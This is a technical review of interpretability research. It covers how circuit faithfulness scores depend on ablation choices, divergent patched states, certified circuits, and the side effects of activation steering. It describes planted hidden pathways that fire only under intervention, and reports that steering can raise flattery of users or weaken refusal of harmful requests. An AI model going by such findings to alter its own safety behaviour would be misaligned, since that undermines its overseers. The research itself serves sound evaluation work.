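*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in every ablation test of a circuit: the size of the components, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the replacement removes a signal or restores it, and whether it applies to the circuit or to the rest of the network. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

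Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect object circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, although they described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when token positions were ignored. The circuit also scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name comes first.

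The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, which gives lower scores for their circuit. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

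Some of this variation is legitimate, because the circuit's task depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny compiled transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information about token position, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and made all three methods work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

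They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation method and the output measure. In the indirect object task, zero ablation also tests the components that make the model output a name at all, which mean ablation over similar prompts does not test.

The dependence has a mathematical explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that when a faithfulness test patches every component outside the circuit at once, the result is the sum of the components' separate effects plus the interactions within every group of them. In GPT-2 small, they gradually moved six heads of the indirect object circuit from their original values to their replacement values, and each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to how far the head had been moved.

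In recent studies, results still depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits performed slightly better on the group of inputs they came from. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling, in none under mean ablation, and absent under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from corrupted prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both circuits scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a similar circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

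Some conclusions depend less on the choice of replacement. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four kinds of replacement. The area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 when they scored heads with the name movers removed, but ranged from 0.603 to 0.753 when they ablated each head on its own. Researchers can also choose the replacement by a rule. Optimal ablation, for example, inserts the constant that minimises the model's loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists it among the alternatives to zero.

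### How patching leaves the ordinary range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues examine the internal states that interventions create. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

A patch can create such a state even if it only combines values from two ordinary ones. Suppose the states of one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two states on its edge:

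source = c + (r, 0)

target = c + (0, r)

Copying the first coordinate from source to target gives

patched = c + (r, r)

which lies √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any ordinary state. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the two values never occur together.

Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that patching coordinates is certain to stay within the ordinary range only if every combination of the coordinates' ordinary values is an ordinary state. For a convex range, this means a box with sides parallel to the axes. Any correlation that rules out some combinations breaks the condition. However, the theorem guarantees only that patching between some pairs of states will produce a divergent state, and patching between two states near the centre of the disc would not.

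To see whether this happens in practice, they measured the earth mover's distance between intervened and ordinary states. This is the average distance that the points in one cloud would have to move to match another cloud. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of ordinary states. The tests covered three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
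- Sparse autoencoders, with 2,000 reconstructed states from layer 25 of the same model.
- Boundless DAS, with 1,000 patched states from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

All three exceeded the baseline. The autoencoder result is notable because a reconstruction is supposed to leave the state unchanged. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method or its findings.

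### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergent state is harmless for many purposes if later computation ignores what is unusual about it. Suppose the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds an unusual vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the result is the same as without v. Nonlinear computation can ignore a change too. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if the rest of the state normally occurs only with a 3.

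Divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a state (a, b, c, d) and three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than zero. The ordinary A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the ordinary B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state to turn it into an A state.

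| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which no ordinary state activates. Moving that patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states, which is the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), switches unit 3 off. The sum is then zero, and the network no longer outputs A. Because even the average of two ordinary A states fails to produce A in this network, methods that treat averages as typical should be used with caution.

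A hidden pathway can also cause a dormant change, which affects behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that supports it. After the patch on the first B state, the network chooses A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. For ordinary A and B states, the network chooses C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would miss the difference, and testing every context is impossible in a real model.

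Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The patch on the first B state supports the claim that adding a vector makes the network choose A, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally recognises A in this way. Even the harmless vector v is a problem for a claim about individual weights in W, because it can change their separate contributions without changing the total. The argument over whether Makelov and colleagues had found an "illusion" was partly about which kind of claim DAS should support.

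### Training patches to stay close

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence with the counterfactual latent loss, an extra term in the training of DAS. For each patch, the researcher works out which values the variables of the hypothesised algorithm should have afterwards. They then collect ordinary states with exactly those values and average them to get a target, h_CL. The loss for a patched state ĥ is

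L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Training minimises εL_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the usual loss for producing the right answer and ε sets the weight of L_CL.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The original dataset contained few suitable target states, so Grant and colleagues generated additional inputs to obtain more.

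They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS has assigned to the algorithm's variables, and trained with it alone on a small classifier with ten classes and two relevant features. The earth mover's distance along those features was 0.007 with the new loss and 0.032 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was above 99% with both. With the new loss, directions trained on one group of classes also worked better on a differently spaced group. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on the new group (R² = 0.73). The runs also used different losses, so this correlation doesn't establish that divergence caused the errors.

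Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They tested the modified version only in simple synthetic settings and had no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. The loss also takes its targets from the hypothesised algorithm, so its usefulness depends on how accurate that hypothesis is.

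### Does distance reveal a wrong mechanism?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether harmful interventions can be identified by how far they move a model's states from ordinary ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stays inactive on every benchmark prompt but responds when an intervention pushes a later state beyond its usual range. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a noun such as "king".

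They compared distance with a test that looks further downstream. It reruns the patched model while limiting each later MLP neuron to the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. The score is

score = reduction in the logit difference favouring the chosen answer / typical logit difference

A high score means the decision depended on neurons outside their normal range. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting successes that relied on planted pathways in the pronoun task. A pathway is "visible" if at least one neuron leaves its normal range and "in-range" if only the combination of values is abnormal.

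| Model | Distance to nearest ordinary state, visible | Limiting neurons, visible | Limiting neurons, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 |

Distance performed worse than chance because patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary states than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This weakens the case for minimising distance as a remedy, although they did not test the counterfactual latent loss.

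The test did well on visible pathways partly because it looks for exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen had planted. In-range pathways are harder to detect. Moving later activations towards nearby ordinary ones before limiting them raised detection to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.73 in Pythia-6.9B, but left it near chance in the other two models.

DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with visible pathways present, those pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The penalty didn't help much when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. On the pronoun task, at least 92% of the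 remaining successes still relied on visible planted pathways.

Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes from ordinary patching methods in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The rate was higher for a restricted form of DAS that excluded the leading directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement showed this dependence when only the first direction was excluded. Liu and Chen treat these as candidate cases, not confirmed ones, since self-repair after limiting the neurons could distort the score. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about visible pathways, because when pathways were planted, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the visible ones but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones.

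### Circuits in an altered context

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that moving activations outside their plausible range should harm performance much more often than help it. If so, a high score under mean ablation is unlikely to be an accident. This argument is reasonable for a single circuit, but it is weaker when researchers compare many circuits and keep the highest-scoring one, because the altered conditions may harm some circuits more than others.

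*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such comparisons. It uses the term "context distortion" for the change in a circuit's working conditions when an ablation replaces the signals around it. The retained components still compute normally, but on different inputs.

They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, was the negative KL divergence from the full model's output on 100 validation prompts. The behavioural score, Q, was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. (For the task of completing a range of years, Q instead counted valid answers.) They always computed Q with resampling, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q. The two circuits in a pair always had the same size, so neither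 could score higher by keeping more of the model.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made the candidate circuits without a search method, by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. On four tasks in pretrained language models, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs under resampling. For the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, and the circuits that F wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation had a Q 25.5 points lower on average.

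They then compared circuits found by four automated methods on the same tasks. Each entry gives the share of misranked pairs, followed by the average loss in Q from choosing the circuit that F ranks higher.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
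| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask over edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The misranking rates under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4%, seem more serious than the losses. On most of these tasks, each circuit gave 300 answers, so a difference of one percentage point is three answers. Some of the misrankings may be sampling noise between nearly equal circuits. The much larger losses under zero ablation with the learned mask are harder to attribute to sampling noise.

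To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half from pretrained models and half from models with known circuits. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and were misranked on both sets of prompts. Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits and checked whether F now preferred the circuit with the higher Q. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals on the validation prompts, then tested the successful ones on the other prompts.

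In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the available groups of signals, typically the missing inputs of a single component. Resampling caused such problems too, since 49 of the 50 pairs it had misranked were reversible. A signal that is ordinary for the prompt it came from can still disrupt a circuit processing another prompt.

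These reversals are good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit looks more faithful. They don't show what share of all misrankings has this cause, because the pairs were not a random sample and the search had many attempts. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they use restoration only for diagnosis.

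### How much depends on the behavioural score

Q is also measured on circuits in an altered context, because resampling replaces the signals around them. No test can run a circuit by itself, since its components need some input from the missing parts. A higher Q therefore means that a circuit matches the model better under resampling, but not necessarily that it is closer to the model's mechanism.

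This limits what the 13.2% to 24.4% can show. Under resampling, F and Q use the same kind of replacement but different prompts and measures. If a circuit lowers the probability of the model's answer from 51% to 49%, the answer may change while the KL divergence hardly does. Misrankings can therefore occur even if context distortion affects both scores equally. With mean or zero ablation, a misranking shows that two replacements favour different circuits. If Q had used mean ablation, some of the same preferences might have counted as correct.

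The models with known circuits allow a partly independent check. Those circuits matched their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers, so they score highly on Q. In pairs that included the known circuit, F and Q disagreed under resampling in at most 9.3% of cases on any task, and the average loss was at most 0.34 points. Under zero ablation, they disagreed in up to 77.2% of cases, and the average loss reached 61.3 points on one task. This is strong evidence against choosing circuits by zero ablation and much weaker evidence against resampling, at least in these small constructed models.

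The restoration experiment depends less on Q, because F's preference changed when only the surrounding signals changed, however "better" is defined. Q is needed only to conclude that the new preference was the right one.

A circuit can also agree with the model on most answers but fail to reproduce most of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counted correct answers and errors separately. On indirect object identification under mean ablation, four circuits preserved 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The model rarely makes errors on this task, so missing most of them has little effect on a circuit's overall score. A circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) but fewer of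 the correct answers (65.6%).

### Circuits certified for a range of replacements

Instead of choosing one replacement value, a researcher can require a circuit to work with all values in a range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably meet this requirement. For a chosen input x and a region Z of possible inputs, they call a circuit patching-robust if

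‖circuit(x, with α outside it) − model(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the model produces on inputs in Z

where α contains the activations of all components outside the circuit, and δ is the largest difference in output that the researcher will accept.

Z contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling can't establish this. Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join two copies of the network. One copy receives any input z from Z and supplies its activations to the components outside the circuit in the other copy, which processes x. The verifier must prove that the output stays within δ of the original for every z. The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

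They compared the resulting circuits with those the same search found using zero or mean ablation. The table shows how often each kind of circuit met the requirement over the whole range.

| Images | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Certified | Average size of certified circuit | Average time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 65.6 filters | 90 minutes |
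| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 17.0 neurons | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 34.3 filters | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5.4 filters | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were about as small as the others but took more computing time to find. The ordinary searches took less than a second on average.

A stronger version of the guarantee also helps with redundant components. A search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit where no single component can be removed, even though two could be removed together without harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit is robust to changes in both the input and the replacements, the range of replacements covers the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from two allowed states is also allowed. Grant and colleagues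 showed that this last kind of closure fails for most shapes, so trained networks may seldom satisfy it exactly.

Certification removes the dependence on a single replacement value, but the researcher still has to choose Z, δ and the inputs x. It also checks only the output, so a certified circuit could reach the right result through a different mechanism than the full model uses. The main obstacle to certifying circuits in language models is scale. These experiments used small image networks from verification benchmarks, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

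## Side effects of steering on other behaviours, from 2025

An experiment on a circuit usually lasts for one run, so an unusual internal state matters only if it misleads the researcher. Steering is meant for regular use and shifts a model's activations throughout every answer, so users are exposed to whatever else the shift changes.

### How researchers make and apply a steering direction

Steering directions are usually computed as a difference of means. A researcher writes pairs of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that suppresses it, and records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction v. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used about 50 pairs for each behaviour. They then multiplied v by the strength α and by the typical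 length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and added the result at every token of the prompt and the answer.

Steering can change behaviours other than the intended one. The direction v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts that bring out politeness also call for longer answers, v will encode length as well. Any later component that reads from a direction not at right angles to v will also respond to it.

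Steering can do harm on inputs that don't need it, even when the direction carries only the intended feature. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic language. Given "Once upon a time", the unsteered model continued with an old man who lived in a forest and had two sons. When they added a difference-of-means vector at every token, the model continued with a programmer's problem about creating an instance of a class.

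The side effects of steering depend on its strength. According to *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), the quality of the result depends heavily on the coefficient and the length of the steering vector, so the same direction may look precise in one study and destructive in another.

### What an average score can hide

Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The aggregate scores hid this difference because they didn't separate the two kinds of output. Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the activation space more anisotropic, meaning that activations vary mostly along a few shared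 directions, so steering one behaviour disturbs others. Whether or not this explanation is right, researchers should score targeted and untargeted behaviour separately.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, did this for five steering methods and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 17 datasets in seven areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. "Effectiveness" is the improvement in the area that a researcher steers. "Entanglement" measures the change in all the others:

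entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If steering raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. But averaging across datasets can still obscure a single large failure. A fall of 30 points on one of ten datasets, with no change on the other nine, gives an entanglement of only 9.5.

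Steering caused large changes in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, and in moral and political judgements, whatever its target. Entanglement in the most affected area exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two models, but it stayed below 2% for reasoning. A developer who checked only reasoning scores would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

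The direction of a side effect was hard to predict from the purpose of the steering. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting a supplied text, Gemma-2-2B's answers to political questions moved left and Llama-3.1-8B's moved right. The direction could also depend on the steering method. When the researchers used two methods to reduce unsupported factual claims in Llama-3.1-8B, one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while the other increased them.

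Each method's summary score is its effectiveness divided by its entanglement. A method that does very little can still score well. One method had ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 for reducing bias in two of the models, although its effect on bias was small. Some ratios were negative, which means that the target behaviour got worse, since entanglement can't be negative.

### Three kinds of specificity

Some untargeted behaviours are closer to the target than others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

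- General specificity is the preservation of fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity is the preservation of properties closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity is the preservation of those related properties when the inputs change, for example when someone adds misleading material.

They found that most earlier evaluations of steering covered only general specificity, a gap like the one in early tests of weight edits.

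In one of their cases, steering is meant to make a model follow a short text supplied with a question when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that the Arkansas Razorbacks won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. If the text says the Duke Blue Devils won, the steered model should answer "Duke" when asked who won. Without a text, it should still answer "Arkansas", which tests control specificity. The test of robust specificity supplies a true but irrelevant statement, that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996, and the right answer is again "Arkansas".

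The table shows accuracy before and after steering with a difference of means.

| Model | Text with a new answer (target) | General knowledge (MMLU) | No text | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 55% → 62% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 62% → 60% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 49% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 29% → 24% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

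Steering worked as intended in every model and mostly preserved the answers to questions asked without an accompanying text. When a distracting text was included, steering sharply reduced accuracy. Gemma-2-2B had the smallest drop in percentage points, but its accuracy was only 14% before steering and fell to nearly zero.

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern with the four other methods they tried. One of them, which optimises the vector to make the desired answers more likely, also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 27 points.

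The examples used to make the directions may explain the failure. Some were questions without a text, paired with the original answers, to protect the model's use of its own knowledge. Others included a text whose answer the model should adopt, but none included an irrelevant text. The examples therefore didn't distinguish "use the text if it answers the question" from "use the text". On this reading, the failure is partly the intended change occurring on inputs where it wasn't wanted. Adding distracting texts to the examples might help with similar distractors, but a developer can't list every way in which inputs may change.

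### A matrix of 67 behaviours

The benchmarks above start from a few chosen targets, while Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of many behaviours affects all the others. They also note earlier findings that steering a model for harmless purposes can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The study covered 67 behaviours in seven groups, from coding and tutoring to creative writing and safety, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A behaviour counted as a source, meaning one that could be steered, only if its direction reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. All 67 behaviours could be targets.

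A side effect is visible only when the prompt gives the behaviour a chance to appear. A request to fix a function, for instance, gives little opportunity for empathy. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts, such as ambiguous requests, coding problems and messages from upset users. For every source and prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, or about 128,000 answers for each steered model. They limited the range of strengths for each source so that the text didn't degenerate. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

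For one source i, target j and prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores s at the different strengths α. Its slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. The average slope over all prompts, Mᵢⱼ, fills one cell of the cross-effect matrix. Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives the total change in score, 0.4. Ong and colleagues report effects in this second form, because a slope on its own is hard to compare between sources with different ranges.

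To separate effects from noise, they divided each average slope by its standard error:

t = Mᵢⱼ / (σᵢⱼ / √P)

Here σᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts and P is the number of prompts. If the average slope is 10 and the standard deviation is 20, then t is 4.9 with 96 prompts, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. But with more than 3,000 cells per model, many would pass an ordinary significance test by chance, so the paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported effects to 5%.

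The effect was significant in 33% to 50% of the tested cells, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09, and steering it towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92.

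A control that steered with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007. This suggests that the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general, but the control covered only six cells and one random seed. It is also a weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any given feature.

Other checks give more reason to trust the matrix. Matrices built from two halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a judge from another model family ranked answers much as the first did (0.93). The evidence that people would agree with the judge is weaker. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the team's preset standard on only four.

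### One pattern behind most of the effects

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation at one end to short, punchy answers at the other. Steering many of the behaviours therefore also changes how much the model elaborates.

The pattern could have come from the judge, if it gave longer answers higher marks on everything. To check this, Ong and colleagues analysed scores for unsteered answers, where the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. Length differences accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the matrices. The pattern also remained when they removed the judge's usual response to length from the scores. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from steering.

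They also estimated how many patterns the matrix contains, using the participation ratio

(Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

where σₖ is the strength of pattern k. Four equally strong patterns give a ratio of 4, and weak ones add little. With all targets on a common scale, the ratio was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices. Hundreds of side effects thus come largely from a handful of shared patterns.

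A developer still can't correct for verbosity and ignore the rest, because in about half of the significant cells, most of the effect remained after the researchers removed the leading pattern. In the Gemma models, that pattern accounted for less than half of the effects on the main safety behaviours.

### Why similarity cannot predict opposite effects

Cosine similarity between steering directions is an unreliable guide to side effects, because steering one behaviour often fails to increase another whose direction is similar. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter test that required good evidence for both signs at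 once.

Any symmetric measure f must fail on such pairs, since

f(vᵢ, vⱼ) = f(vⱼ, vᵢ)

It makes the same prediction for both effects, so it gets at most one of the two signs right.

Opposite effects are possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction by which later layers, or a researcher's probe, detect it. Consider a model with a two-dimensional state:

| Behaviour | Steering direction v | Detection direction r |
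|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The effect of steering one behaviour on another is the product of the first behaviour's steering direction v and the second's r. Steering either behaviour raises that behaviour by 1. Steering A also raises B by 1, while steering B lowers A by 1. The two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero and does not predict either side effect.

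Asymmetry alone doesn't explain how poorly similarity predicts side effects. If 26% of the mutual pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get 87% of the signs in those pairs right. In practice, raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in unseen cells, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Cosine similarity to a safety-related direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on the safety behaviour tested, so the data don't support treating a low similarity as a sign that steering is safe, as developers sometimes do.

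### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replace the symmetric comparison with a forecast that treats source and target differently. It needs the source's steering direction and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the model, but no steered ones:

1. Record the activations for each answer at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later.
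2. For each target j, train a linear probe rⱼ that estimates the judge's score from the later activations.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. Multiply the steering direction by W to estimate how the change will look at the later layer, and compare the result with the probe.

The forecast is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive value predicts that steering i will increase j, and a negative value predicts a decrease. In the two-dimensional example, where W leaves the state unchanged, the predicted sign is correct for both effects.

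The table compares methods on sources whose measured effects were held out. Each number is the average rank correlation between a source's predicted and measured effects, for targets that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Steering direction compared with the probe, without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
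| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the actual change after steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast ranks side effects clearly better than cosine similarity does, but is still far below the limit. Actually steering the model and applying the same probes hardly improves the ranking, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. They learn what a behaviour looks like in ordinary text, and it may look different in a steered model.

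For the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, the forecast gave the right sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. Raw cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and its difference from the forecast was too small to rule out chance in any of the models. The forecast's main advantage in predicting signs is therefore that it also works for behaviours nobody has managed to steer, whereas the cosine method needs a steering direction for both behaviours.

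Some targets are sensitive to almost any steering, and a target's average response to other sources identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. But calculating that average requires a matrix of effects that has already been measured. The tenth of cells that the forecast flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest effects, so a developer could use it to decide which behaviours to test first, but not to skip testing.

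### Overlapping subspaces

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, offer a geometric account of similar interactions. They represent each behaviour by a plane in activation space instead of a single direction. They measure the overlap between two planes as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 0 if the planes are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Overlap is symmetric, so they also measure the angle between the source behaviour's plane and the directions that track the model's final decision, which depends only on the source behaviour.

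The main experiments covered five categories of request that a model should decline, such as requests for pirated material. They removed one category's plane from the activations and measured how the model's preference between declining and complying changed in every category. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average effect on the other categories was 91% to 96% as large as the effect on the category itself. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller.

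These side effects are large partly because of the study's design. All five categories end in the same decision, and the planes that Sharma and colleagues removed included the directions that track this decision. They excluded those directions only when measuring overlap. The result is good evidence that a model doesn't store a separate decision for each category, but it is weaker evidence about behaviours as different as empathy and concise writing.

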